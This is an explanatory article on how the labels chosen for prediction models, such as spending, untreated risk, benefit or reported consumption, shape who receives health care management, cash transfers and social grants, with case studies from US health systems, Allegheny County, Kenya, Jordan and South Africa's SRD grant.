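Laboratory values are a useful check because they do not depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis. They also show severity, whereas diabetes adds one to a count of conditions whether the patient has normal blood sugar or is close to a serious complication. However, the values exist only for people who were tested, so they cannot reveal illness in someone who stayed away from care altogether.

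Decision dependency could also have distorted the comparison if the programme had quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests for this and ruled out a large effect.

In the hospital's data, chronic conditions were a better proxy for health need than spending, but a model trained on recorded conditions will still give low scores to people with undiagnosed illnesses. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with a national health survey that gives people a blood test for diabetes and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it. A label that combines the test result and the answer probably captures who has diabetes, while a label based on the answer alone would mostly capture who has been diagnosed and could underestimate the risk for groups with less access to doctors.

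### Working with the manufacturer

After completing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. After accounting for risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, which indicated that the bias was not limited to one hospital.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was likely, since the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions. Even so, the experiment showed that the company could remove most of the measured gap by changing only the label.

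New York State officials asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, according to a commentary by the NYCLU, a civil liberties organisation. The researchers, who took no payment, said they hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

It is unclear whether Optum ever did so. Optum's 2022 white paper, *Symmetry Risk Engine*, describes the software behind Impact Pro, which the NYCLU commentary identifies as the product in the study. The paper lists models that predict future cost, hospital admission and avoidable emergency visits, and mentions a review board that considers effects on health equity. None of the standard models it lists uses a combined label for health and cost, although customers can build their own models.

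A worked example in the white paper shows how contact with doctors raises a cost score. A 62-year-old woman with diabetes and several other conditions has a score of 5.16, so the model expects her to cost more than five times the average. The basic marker for diabetes adds only 0.05, while her 15 recent bouts of diabetes care, all within three months, add 1.31. With the same illnesses but only five bouts of care, her score would be about 4.29. This makes sense for predicting cost, because people who see doctors often do cost more. But if she had missed those appointments because she couldn't get time off work, she would rank lower for extra help.

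### What such tools predict now

Obermeyer testified to the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He also disclosed that he had co-founded a company that tests health algorithms.

Spending is still a standard label. Milliman, an actuarial firm, reports that more than 300 healthcare organisations use its risk models. The current version, tested on data from 2022 and 2023, predicts a person's annual healthcare spending. The firm suggests that more accurate predictions can lead to better referrals for care management. Milliman leaves past costs out of the features because they may reflect poor treatment or social circumstances. Excluding them may reduce the influence of unequal access on the scores, but the model still learns to predict spending, which unequal access also affects.

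Some cost models may show little bias of this kind. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Baird, 2020) tested two of Milliman's models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It used a method similar to the 2019 study's and found no sign of racial bias in either model. Milliman was testing its own product, and the test did not cover people with commercial insurance, who made up most of the patients in the 2019 study. But the result suggests that reviewers need to test each cost model on the people it will rank.

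Some public programmes have moved away from using spending to measure health need. Maryland uses models that estimate each patient's risk of a particular health event in the following month, such as an avoidable hospital visit. The models cover about 2.1 million people on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, according to *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026). Doctors' practices and health plans use the scores to rank their patients for help with coordinating care.

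California has gone further by treating low use of care as a possible sign of need. The state's Department of Health Care Services describes a new system for sorting members of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, into risk tiers in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026). For both adults and children, separate models predict harmful health events, failure to get needed care (such as a follow-up appointment after an emergency visit), and social problems such as unstable housing. A person's overall tier is the highest that any of these models assigns, so someone who rarely sees a doctor can still reach the high-risk tier. In tests, more than half of the adults in that tier had at least one of the predicted outcomes within a year. The tier contained 23 percent of all adults who had such an outcome, partly because the state wanted it to hold no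 more than about a tenth of members.

From 1 January 2027, Medi-Cal health plans must use these tiers when they decide whom to contact first, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. Before this, plans chose their own methods, and many bought commercial tools. The new models still rely on insurance claims and eligibility records, so they may miss needs that appear in neither. They also do not predict missed care for people who have both Medicare and Medi-Cal, because the state did not have their Medicare claims. In January 2023 that group included 1.5 million adults, about one in six adults in the programme.

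## Predicting need, risk or benefit from help

Maryland and California predict events such as avoidable hospital visits, which are closer to health need than spending is. But whether a patient is hospitalized depends partly on whether someone helped them first. So an agency has to decide whether to predict what has usually happened to people like an applicant, what would happen to the applicant without help, or how much difference help would make.

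### Two places for three applicants

Let Y be 1 if a person suffers a bad outcome, such as losing their home, and 0 if they do not. Let X be the features the agency holds about them. E[Y|X], read as "the expected value of Y given X", is the average of Y among people with the same features. Because Y is either 0 or 1, this average is the share of them who suffered the outcome. A model trained on past records in the usual way estimates E[Y|X].

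Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without help, and Y(1) is the outcome the same person would have with help. The agency only ever sees one of the two. E[Y(0)|X] is the average outcome without help, or the *untreated risk*. E[Y(0) − Y(1)|X] is the *benefit*, the amount by which help lowers the risk. (For a good outcome such as income, the subtraction goes the other way.)

Suppose a tenancy support scheme has two places and three applicants, P, Q and R. Its files cover many past tenants like each applicant. Staff supported all of those like Q and none of those like P or R.

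| Applicant | Risk without help | Risk with help | Rate in past records | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Q | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30 points |
| R | 40% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

A model trained on the records ranks P first, R second and Q last. Helping P and R lowers their risks by a total of 15 percentage points. Ranking by untreated risk selects P and Q, for a total reduction of 35 points, and ranking by benefit selects Q and R, for a reduction of 40. Over a hundred such choices, the three rankings would save about 15, 35 and 40 homes respectively.

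The recorded rate for people like Q is only 30 percent because staff supported them. If the scheme stops supporting them because of the low score, their risk doubles.

### How investigations changed the records in Allegheny County

This is decision dependency, which also explains why the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies it in child welfare. US agencies receive over 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and staff decide which to investigate. An investigation can lead to services that make the family safer and another report less likely.

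The researchers used more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. Their label was whether someone reported the family again within six months. They trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a second model only on calls that staff had not investigated. The second model estimates E[Y(0)|X], the risk of another report if nobody investigates.

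The ordinary model did better on the standard test, which compares scores with what actually happened. The second model seemed to overestimate risk, but this would be expected even if its scores were right, since some families had become safer after an investigation. A test on only the uninvestigated calls found little difference between the models, because it left out the families whose outcomes the county had changed.

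Coston and colleagues therefore used a third test, called *doubly robust* estimation, which fills in an untreated outcome for every family. Let s be the second model's score for a family and π the estimated chance that staff investigate a family with those features. An investigated family gets the value s. An uninvestigated family gets:

s + (Y − s) / (1 − π)

The second term corrects the score using the family's real outcome. If staff investigate three quarters of similar families, π is 0.75 and the correction is multiplied by four, because each uninvestigated family represents four similar families. The average of these values estimates the untreated risk of the whole group. With enough data, this estimate is accurate if either s or π comes from a correct model. By this test, the second model was well calibrated and the ordinary model underestimated risk.

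The test uses the second model's own scores and shares its assumptions, so the researchers also looked at whether social workers later removed the child from home, which they do in the most serious cases. If the county had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the ordinary model would have caught just over half of the cases that ended in removal, and the second model 73 percent. The ordinary model scored 0.48 at predicting removal and the second model 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A score of 0.62 is still modest, and the comparison assumes that social workers are good judges of danger.

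The standard test was also misleading about race. Staff were more likely to investigate calls about Black families, so the records understated those families' untreated risk more than other families'. The second model appeared badly calibrated by race on the standard test but was well calibrated on the third. An agency that relied on the standard test might have adjusted the wrong model. Coston and colleagues show that adjusting a model to treat groups equally on recorded outcomes can make it treat them less equally on untreated outcomes.

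### What the repair assumes

Training on people who got no help is the usual repair for decision dependency. It requires three assumptions.

*Consistency* means that the outcome recorded for a person who got no help is the one they would have without help, and that helping one person does not change another person's outcome. Coston and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for investigations of separate families. It would be less reasonable for a scheme that finds flats for clients in a city with few vacancies, because each flat a client gets is one that somebody else cannot rent.

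*Exchangeability*, or the absence of confounding, means that among people with the same features, those who got help and those who did not would have fared equally well without it. Suppose half the tenants with files like Q's have a landlord who has gone to court. Without help, their risk is 80 percent, while the other half's is 40 percent. If staff learn about the court cases by telephone and help only the tenants involved, a model trained on the tenants who got no help will give everyone like Q a score of 40 percent instead of 60. Coston and colleagues accept that nobody can test this assumption, but think it plausible for the hotline because their data contained most of what the call staff knew.

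*Positivity* requires everyone to have had some chance of getting no help. The tenancy scheme fails this because staff supported every past tenant like Q, so anyone applying the repair would have to guess Q's risk from people like P and R. If one in ten had missed out, the records would show a rate of 33 percent for people like Q overall but 60 percent for those without support, and the repair could work. Coston and colleagues suggest setting aside cases that staff always treat alike, because staff don't need a score to decide those. But if the agency wants a model to replace staff judgement, the people in those cases may be the ones a wrong score would harm most.

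Even when all three assumptions hold, the repair gives only the risk without help. To estimate benefit, the agency also needs to know how similar people fare with help, and the tenancy scheme has never helped anyone like P or R. A randomised trial can provide both outcomes for comparison, because chance rather than staff decides who gets help.

### The poorest and those who gained most in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a trial of this kind. The charity GiveDirectly gave poor households in Siaya County, western Kenya, one-off payments of about $1,000, or about three quarters of an average household's annual spending there. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages qualified. They surveyed eligible households in all the villages before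 the payments and again 9 to 31 months after the planned start, which gave them 4,749 households to analyse.

The researchers used 16 facts of the kind that anti-poverty programmes collect, such as household size, livestock and meals eaten the day before. One model predicted how much each household would consume per person without the payment, and another predicted how much the payment would raise the household's total consumption. Each household's predictions came from models trained on other households. The researchers then compared the half of households they predicted to be poorest with the half they predicted to gain most, two groups that could overlap.

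The poorest half consumed 45 percent less per person than the half that gained most from the payment. But the payment raised consumption by 64 percent more in the high-gain half than in the poorest half. It also raised assets and income more in the high-gain half, though the difference was smaller.

Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gain from the payment. Larger households consumed more per person without the payment and gained more from it, possibly because they could spare someone to try a risky but profitable venture. The poorest households more often had a young or elderly head. Selecting households by expected gain would therefore have moved money away from many older people.

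The answer also depended on how the researchers measured the gain. There was some evidence that poorer households gained more on an index of food security, which includes questions about skipped meals, but they gained less on total food spending. Haushofer and colleagues explain that the index works like a per-person measure, and the same payment goes further in a small household. The trial removed decision dependency, but someone still had to choose which outcome to count as a benefit.

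Predictions of benefit can also be badly wrong. When the researchers tried using ordinary regression to select households, it greatly overestimated how much those households would gain. They discovered this by comparing selected households in treated villages with selected households in untreated ones. An agency without a trial could not have made that comparison.

These results come from one programme in an already poor population, and Niehaus is a co-founder and board member of GiveDirectly. They are still strong evidence that the poorest people do not always gain the most.

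### Who should come first

Economists combine the two aims with a *social welfare function*, which gives a value W to each level of consumption and adds up the values for everyone. Haushofer and colleagues mainly use this one:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

Here y is consumption per person. As α approaches 0, an extra dollar counts the same for everyone, while a larger α gives more weight to people who have less. Suppose one person lives on $400 and would gain $200 from a payment, while another lives on $900 and would gain $350. When α is 0, the second person should get the payment. When α is 0.001, the two gains are worth almost the same, 122 and 120. When α is 0.0075, the poorer person's gain is worth about 36 times as much.

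The 2022 working paper concluded that selecting only the poorest was generally a bad choice, even for a government that strongly favours redistribution. The published version (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for governments whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". The trial cannot settle what α should be, so the working paper draws on estimates of people's attitudes to risk in their own income, on the reasoning that someone who did not know which household they would belong to would choose a rule much as they would choose a gamble. But a person may accept a gamble for themselves and still object to a policy that leaves the poorest with nothing.

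People who want the greatest total benefit can object that choosing P over R in a hundred rounds would save five fewer homes. *Prioritarianism* is the opposing view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Help lowers P's risk by 5 points and R's by 10, so a prioritarian should put P first only if each point counts at least twice as much for P as for R.

Others hold that people in need have a claim to help regardless of how much they would benefit. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, note that policymakers may value helping people in great need even if those people gain less than others would. This position is hard to defend when the help does nothing, as in Haushofer and colleagues' example of business training for people who are unable to run a business.

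People may gain little from a loan or a grant because they lack skills or connections, which may also be part of why they are poor. Ranking by benefit then counts the same disadvantage against them again. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government could direct cash to those who gain most from it while other programmes address the barriers that hold back the poorest.

The two sides would agree in practice if the people at highest risk also gained most. This is somewhat plausible, because someone with a 5 percent risk can gain at most 5 percentage points, while someone with a 90 percent risk could gain up to 90. But the risk only sets an upper limit on the benefit, so people at high risk may still gain little. A trial can measure how much each group gains, but not how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone worse off. Officials have to decide that, and they should state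 their decision before anyone chooses a label.

### Learning whether help works while still giving it

Most agencies have no trial to draw on, and they may be reluctant to run one if it means refusing help to people in obvious need. Wilder and Welle propose a lottery in which people with greater need have better odds. The agency chooses p(X), the chance of an offer for someone with features X, so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

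E[1/p(X) + 1/(1 − p(X))]

This reflects how uncertain the estimate of the programme's average effect will be. The agency also sets a budget and a minimum for how well the offers must match need. For one person, the expression equals 4 when the chance of an offer is 50 percent, about 11 when it is 90 percent and about 101 when it is 99 percent. Near-certain offers therefore add a lot of uncertainty, and cutting someone's chance from 99 to 90 percent removes most of it while taking little away from them. In the best designs, people with the highest need are very likely to get an offer, those with the lowest need are unlikely to, and the chance changes fastest between the two.

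Wilder and Welle tested the idea on Allegheny County's records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They measured need as the predicted chance of at least four emergency department visits in a year for the first group, and of returning to jail within a year for the second. The lottery could achieve 90 percent of the best possible result in reaching people in need, while requiring about 1.5 to 3 times as many participants as an ordinary trial. The usual alternative, comparing people just above and just below a threshold, required 4 to 10 times as many participants and shows the effect only for people near the threshold.

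This test was a simulation, so nobody received or lost a service. The researchers usually assumed that help cut everyone's risk by a tenth, but other assumptions gave similar results. The design mainly estimates the average effect and gives less evidence about people with very high or very low scores. It might therefore show that a programme works long before it shows whether people like Q gain more than people like P. The lottery's odds also depend on the measure of need. If emergency visits are a poor proxy for the need for housing, the lottery will favour the wrong people.

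### Better predictions, more places or better help

Suppose the agency running the tenancy scheme ranks applicants by untreated risk and so avoids 35 points of harm. If it knew each applicant's exact benefit, it would avoid 40. With a third place, it could help all three applicants and avoid 45. If it instead improved its support so that P's risk fell to 60 percent rather than 85, it would avoid 60 points without changing the model. The numbers are invented, but an agency with money to spend faces the same kinds of choice.

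In a 2025 paper on finding the worst-off, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare extra capacity with better prediction using a *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from a small increase in places divided by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction. If one more percentage point of capacity finds an extra 3 percent of the worst-off, and one more point of explained variation finds an extra 1 percent, the ratio is 3. The agency should then add places unless a point of capacity costs more than three times as much as a point of prediction.

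The ratio is very high when an agency can reach only a small fraction of the people it is looking for. Better prediction is most valuable when accuracy is either very low or very high. An agency that knows almost nothing about its applicants gains a lot from its first useful information. If predictions are nearly perfect and there are exactly as many places as people in need, a little more accuracy removes most of the remaining mistakes.

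In the German employment records used in that paper, the model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. About 15 percent of cases lasted more than a year. An office that contacted the 10 percent of jobseekers with the highest scores would find 28 percent of these cases, and one that contacted the top 25 percent would find 56 percent. To find 75 percent, it would have to contact about 40 percent of jobseekers. A far simpler model, a set of yes-or-no questions that fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 percent fewer cases. The office could make up for that by contacting more people, and caseworkers could read the simpler model.

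This way of counting treats everyone in the worst-off group the same, whether they would benefit a lot from help, like Q, or very little, like P. Buying more places is worthwhile only if the service works.

Some programmes may hardly need individual predictions. In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system to predict which pupils were at risk of not graduating from high school. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), Perdomo and colleagues found that such systems could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. The paper also cites work on preventing evictions that reached the opposite result, where contacting individuals at high risk did much better than choosing whole neighbourhoods.

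The best use of money can also depend on how success is defined. In the 2026 paper, the researchers simulated a cash programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme paid each recipient $100 and could spend $13 per household on a short survey to estimate poverty. It began by surveying 20 percent of households and paying 5 percent. When the researchers measured success by the number of poor households reached, this balance was already about right, and any extra money should have gone to both surveys and payments.

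They then changed the goal so that a dollar counted eight times as much for a household that consumed half as much. Under this goal, the programme should have spent less on payments and more on surveys, because it mattered much more whether money went to the very poorest or to people just under the poverty line. Both goals favour the poor, and an agency might choose between them without much thought.

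The researchers also varied the size of the payment in their simulations. Under the second goal, with surveys still covering 20 percent of households, larger payments to fewer people would have worked better. With a much bigger budget, smaller payments to many more households would have been better. The simulations assumed a formula for the value of extra money and did not measure what recipients gained, so an agency would need evidence from its own programme before acting on the results.

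## Estimating poverty for cash payments

Most people who apply for cash payments in poorer countries have no payslip or tax return. They work in the informal sector, where there are no verifiable records of their earnings, as *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) points out. The researchers in Kenya and Ethiopia asked each household what it consumed, but officials running a national programme can rarely do that for every applicant. Many governments instead survey a sample in detail and use a model to estimate how poor everyone else is from facts officials can check quickly. Economists call this a *proxy means test*.

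### One household's score

A statistical office interviews a few thousand households about what they consumed and notes visible facts such as the roof, the livestock and the number of people. A regression finds the weights that best predict consumption per person from those facts. Officials then collect the same facts from all applicants, apply the weights and pay the households whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off. The regression usually predicts the logarithm of consumption, so each fact changes the prediction by a percentage instead of a fixed sum.

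Amina Said, an invented applicant, lives with five relatives in a house with a thatched roof. She owns two cows and finished primary school. The weights in this example are also invented.

| Fact | Weight | Amina's household |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Each person in the household | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Metal roof | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each cow | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Head finished primary school | 0.15 | 0.15 |
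| Total | | 1.19 |

A logarithm of 1.19 corresponds to a prediction of $3.29 a day per person. The cut-off is $3.00, so the household gets nothing. The family has actually lived on $2.40 a day per person since Amina's husband lost his job in town, but the form has no question about that. If Amina sold both cows, the prediction would fall to $2.80 and the household would qualify. It would also qualify if a nephew moved in, even one who earned a wage, because a seventh person lowers the prediction to $2.92.

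The "proxies" in the test's name are the model's features, such as the roof and the cows. The label is the consumption that families reported in the survey, which is itself a proxy for how poor they are. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may not reflect how individuals within the household live. For example, a widow may eat less than the relatives who took her in, and no set of weights could reveal this if the survey recorded only the household's total.

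### How many poor households the test misses

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tested several versions of the method on surveys from nine African countries. The standard version helped screen out people who were not poor, but it also excluded many who were and was especially bad at reaching the poorest.

This is partly because a regression predicts an average. If households with the same features as Amina's live on anything from $1.50 to $6 a day, the model predicts $3.29 for all of them, including the one on $1.50. Versions that concentrate on poor households generally did better. One of these, quantile regression, can estimate a level other than the average, such as the one that only a fifth of similar households fall below.

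An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people are poor and what share get paid. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2024) uses survey data to build tests for Malawi and Tanzania. In Malawi, about 7 percent of all households were poor but missed by the model, and 13 percent were not poor but selected. In Tanzania, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. The table converts these figures into approximate exclusion and inclusion errors and compares each test with a lottery for the same number of places.

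| | Malawi | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Households that are poor | 65% | 41% |
| Households the model selects | 71% | 45% |
| Exclusion error, model | 11% | 27% |
| Exclusion error, lottery | 29% | 55% |
| Inclusion error, model | 18% | 33% |
| Inclusion error, lottery | 35% | 59% |

Much of Malawi's low exclusion error comes from selecting 71 percent of households, since choosing that many at random would miss only 29 percent of the poor. The model still does far better than chance in both countries. But if a programme could pay only the poorest tenth, a similar model would probably have an exclusion error above 11 percent.

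People who know their neighbours can also do the ranking. In an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, Alatas and colleagues compared a proxy means test with ranking by villagers, from richest to poorest, and with a hybrid of the two. The proxy means test was somewhat better at finding people who consumed less than $2 a day, but not by enough to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. The researchers found no sign that local elites had captured the process. Villagers seemed to define poverty differently from the $2-a-day measure, and they were more satisfied when the community chose.

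Whether the villagers made more mistakes therefore depends on whom the programme is meant to help. They did if it is meant for people below $2 a day, but if it is meant for those the community regards as poor, the consumption survey is the wrong standard for judging the villagers' choices.

### Weighting errors by poverty

Dietrich and colleagues deal with the objection that error rates treat all mistakes as equal by giving each household a weight:

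weight = (poverty line / consumption per person)^ρ

A higher ρ gives more weight to poorer households, as a higher α does in the Kenyan study. If ρ is 1, a dollar has a weight of 2 for a household at half the poverty line and 0.5 for a household at twice the line. Paying the second household instead of the first therefore loses three quarters of the value.

The researchers simulated programmes with a fixed budget that was enough to pay one unit to every household that was actually poor. If a model classified too many households as poor, each payment shrank. They measured how much welfare each programme lost compared with one that made no mistakes.

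In Malawi, a more complex machine-learning model predicted consumption better than a simple linear one and classified slightly more households correctly. But it led to a greater loss of welfare, mainly because of the size of its payments. When the researchers paid a fixed share of households instead, most of the difference in welfare disappeared.

The Tanzanian case study concerned label bias. An earlier survey project had randomly assigned about 4,000 households to different ways of reporting consumption. Some kept diaries, while others reported from memory. People reporting from memory tend to leave things out, especially in large households, where one person may not know what everyone else ate. A model trained on recalled consumption therefore overestimates how poor large households are, and a small household that consumes just as little per person is less likely to be selected.

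Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on recall data and another on diaries, then tested both on the same households, treating the diaries as correct. The two were about equally accurate, at 70 and 72 percent, but the recall model classified 53 percent of households as poor and the diary model 39 percent. The recall model missed fewer poor households, but its payments were smaller and more of them went to people who were not poor. Its welfare loss was up to 5 percentage points greater, which was nearly 30 percent of the total loss. The difference was about 8 points among small households and less than 3 among large ones.

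Part of this result comes from the fixed budget. An agency that paid each recipient a set amount, however many qualified, would have spent more with the recall model and left out fewer poor people. *A very poor means test?* suggests that the type of cut-off also matters. Misreported consumption raised targeting errors by 10 to 34 percent when the cut-off was a poverty line of $1.25 a day, but had little effect when the programme selected a fixed share, such as the poorest 30 percent. In the earlier example, unregistered shelter stays likewise mattered with a fixed threshold but not with a fixed number of places. An agency that uses a fixed share should still check whether small households have slipped down the ranking.

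Dividing consumption by the number of people is also a choice. Suppose a family of four lives on $8 a day and a woman living alone lives on $3. The family is poorer per person, with $2 each. But people who live together share a roof and a cooking fire, so some economists divide by the square root of household size instead. That raises the family's figure to $4, which makes the woman poorer. When Dietrich and colleagues used the square root, recall bias accounted for 80 percent of the welfare loss among small households.

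In the Malawian case study, poverty was 61 percent among households interviewed in the harvest season and 69 percent among those interviewed in the lean season. The researchers trained one model on each season's data and tested both on harvest-season households. The lean-season model overestimated poverty by 16 percentage points. The two models gave different results for 16 percent of small households but only 5 percent of large ones. Even accurate lean-season data could therefore produce the wrong weights for another time of year.

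Outsiders can seldom check for such problems. Dietrich and colleagues looked at ten public programmes in East Africa that used proxy means tests and found the full weights for only one. Governments have a reason to keep the weights secret, since Amina might hide her cows if she knew they counted against her. But governments could publish how and when they measured consumption without revealing any weights.

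### Phone records in place of a survey

A household that no official has visited has no proxy means test score. In a review cited by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, the median registry used for these tests in low- and middle-income countries covered 21 percent of households.

Togo had no comprehensive registry when the pandemic began. For part of its emergency cash programme, Novissi, the government used a model that estimated poverty from mobile phone records. Researchers had trained the model on survey answers from a sample of subscribers, matched to their patterns of phone use. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that the model made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered. It made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than methods that would have needed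 a full registry.

The phone survey used to evaluate the rural programme did not measure consumption, so the researchers used scores from a proxy means test as the benchmark for poverty. That test is itself a model, so the rural results show how well phone use predicts its estimates, including any errors in them. For a hypothetical national programme, the researchers could use consumption data from an earlier household survey, which is a better benchmark.

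*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), a later comparison in Bangladesh, found that a proxy means test was more accurate than phone data, but that phone data was more cost-effective for national programmes that had to screen very many people. Neither method settles how to define poverty, because someone still has to survey a sample to train the model.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

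Jordan's National Aid Fund ranks applicants for its Takaful cash programme with a formula that the World Bank helped to finance. *Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) reported that the formula used 57 social and economic indicators, including electricity use, water use and car ownership. It argued that these indicators can give a false picture of a family's means. A badly insulated home may use a lot of electricity, and a family in a remote village may need an old car even when it can't afford the fuel.

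Such cases show that the formula misjudges some families, as any proxy means test will, but not how often it does so or whether another method would misjudge fewer. To find out, the fund would need to measure consumption for a random sample of applicants, including those it turned down, and publish the errors. Families would also need a way to report details the formula overlooks, such as a car being fifteen years old.

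### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have too little to live on. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government introduced the grant in May 2020 and that about 8 million people receive it. The South African Social Security Agency looks for applicants in government databases and checks with banks how much money each applicant received that month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624. The regulations call this check "a proxy means test", but it uses no regression and doesn't estimate consumption.

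The regulations say that the grant is for people with "insufficient means", defined as those who receive no income or financial support. The bank check uses a month's deposits as a proxy for income and support, and ignores what the money was for. If an unemployed woman receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's children, the check counts all of it as her income, and she loses the R370 grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives the similar examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf.

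The databases had a different fault. Many entries were out of date, so people still appeared on the unemployment insurance or student aid lists after their payments had stopped. A 2021 report by university and Treasury researchers suggested that old employment data was causing 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent, to be wrongly rejected.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. The National Treasury replied that no other method could prove individual income as reliably, and that without the bank check the grant would in effect become universal. It also argued that ignoring loans and large gifts would produce absurd results and could add R60 billion a year to the cost.

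The court accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and waste (Twala, 2025). But it found both the bank and the database checks unconstitutional, and concluded that the government kept the bank check to reduce the number of recipients. The court defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and held that financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it.

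The two sides disagreed partly about what to measure. The Treasury wanted to know whether a person had money this month, while the court asked whether they had money they could rely on. Under the court's definition, a man whose brother chooses to send him R2,000 every month could still qualify, because the brother can stop at any time. Twala held that help from relatives does not relieve the state of its duty.

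Approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital application process. But the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to automated checks. The threshold rose to R624 later that year after another legal challenge.

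An appeal could not correct many of these mistakes, because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The woman with the R700 deposit could not have sent a letter from her sister. The government conceded in the High Court that this restriction was too narrow, and the court struck it down. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the next hearing, the organisations said 99 percent of appeals failed and put the databases' error rate at 33 percent. The high failure rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were sound if appeals rely on the same records.

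The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that counsel for the social security agency said the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The Treasury estimated that the changes to the grant and its threshold that the organisations wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. The organisations' counsel replied that these were maximum figures and that his clients sought gradual increases. He said the R20 increase in 2024 would have cost about R2 billion.

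The court had not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it completes a permanent income support policy.

### Paying people without estimating their poverty

A government could avoid estimating poverty by paying everyone, or everyone in a category such as the elderly, widows or families with children. Brown and colleagues compared such schemes with proxy means tests at the same total cost and found that a basic income, or payments based on a simple demographic scorecard, reduced poverty as much or almost as much as the more elaborate tests. Even with a budget large enough to end poverty if officials had perfect information, every method left the poverty rate at about three quarters of its original level or higher.

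The Tanzanian error rates illustrate the trade-off between targeted and universal payments. Suppose a government has $4,100 to distribute among 100 households, 41 of them poor. At those error rates, the proxy means test would select 45 households, and each would get about $91. Thirty of them would be poor, so two thirds of the money would reach poor households, but 11 poor households would get nothing. If the government paid all 100 households, each would get $41. No poor household would be left out, but only 41 percent of the money would go to the poor. This comparison omits the cost of surveying households, which only the proxy means test requires.

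Someone who cares most about the total amount reaching poor people will prefer the test here. The case for universal payments is stronger if the 11 missed households are among the very poorest, as the African results suggest they often are. People may also accept a universal payment more readily. Dietrich and colleagues note that Uganda ended a grant for vulnerable families in 2015 because communities objected to how it chose recipients. Payments by category are also easy to understand, but they treat age or widowhood as a sign of poverty, so a destitute man of 40 would get nothing.

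Cost is the main objection. South Africa's government has estimated that 18.3 million people meet the grant's conditions. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with a budget of R33.6 billion in 2024/25. Paying every adult would cost more. With 8 million recipients, even perfect selection would leave out over half of the 18.3 million. But a shortage of money does not explain every refusal, because the agency underspent its budget in earlier years while eligible people went without.

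Some programmes respond to events instead of trying to identify poor households one by one. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Program expands its support when satellite measures of drought cross a threshold. The program can therefore help families before they become poor, but it cannot detect a family that loses its income in a year of good rain.

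## Payment errors and past investigations used to predict fraud

South Africa's bank check decides who gets a grant. Many agencies also look for fraud among applicants and recipients, and some use a model to choose whom to check. Designers need past examples of fraud to train such a model. But fraud requires intent, and the files record only that a payment was wrong or that an investigator found something.

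### Fraud and honest mistakes

Suppose three cleaners are each overpaid £80 in benefit. The first deliberately left the wages for an extra shift out of the claim. The second left them out because she thought her employer had reported them. The third was overpaid because an official typed the wrong figure. If the agency labels all three payments "incorrect", a model trained on those labels can't learn to distinguish fraud from mistakes by claimants or officials.

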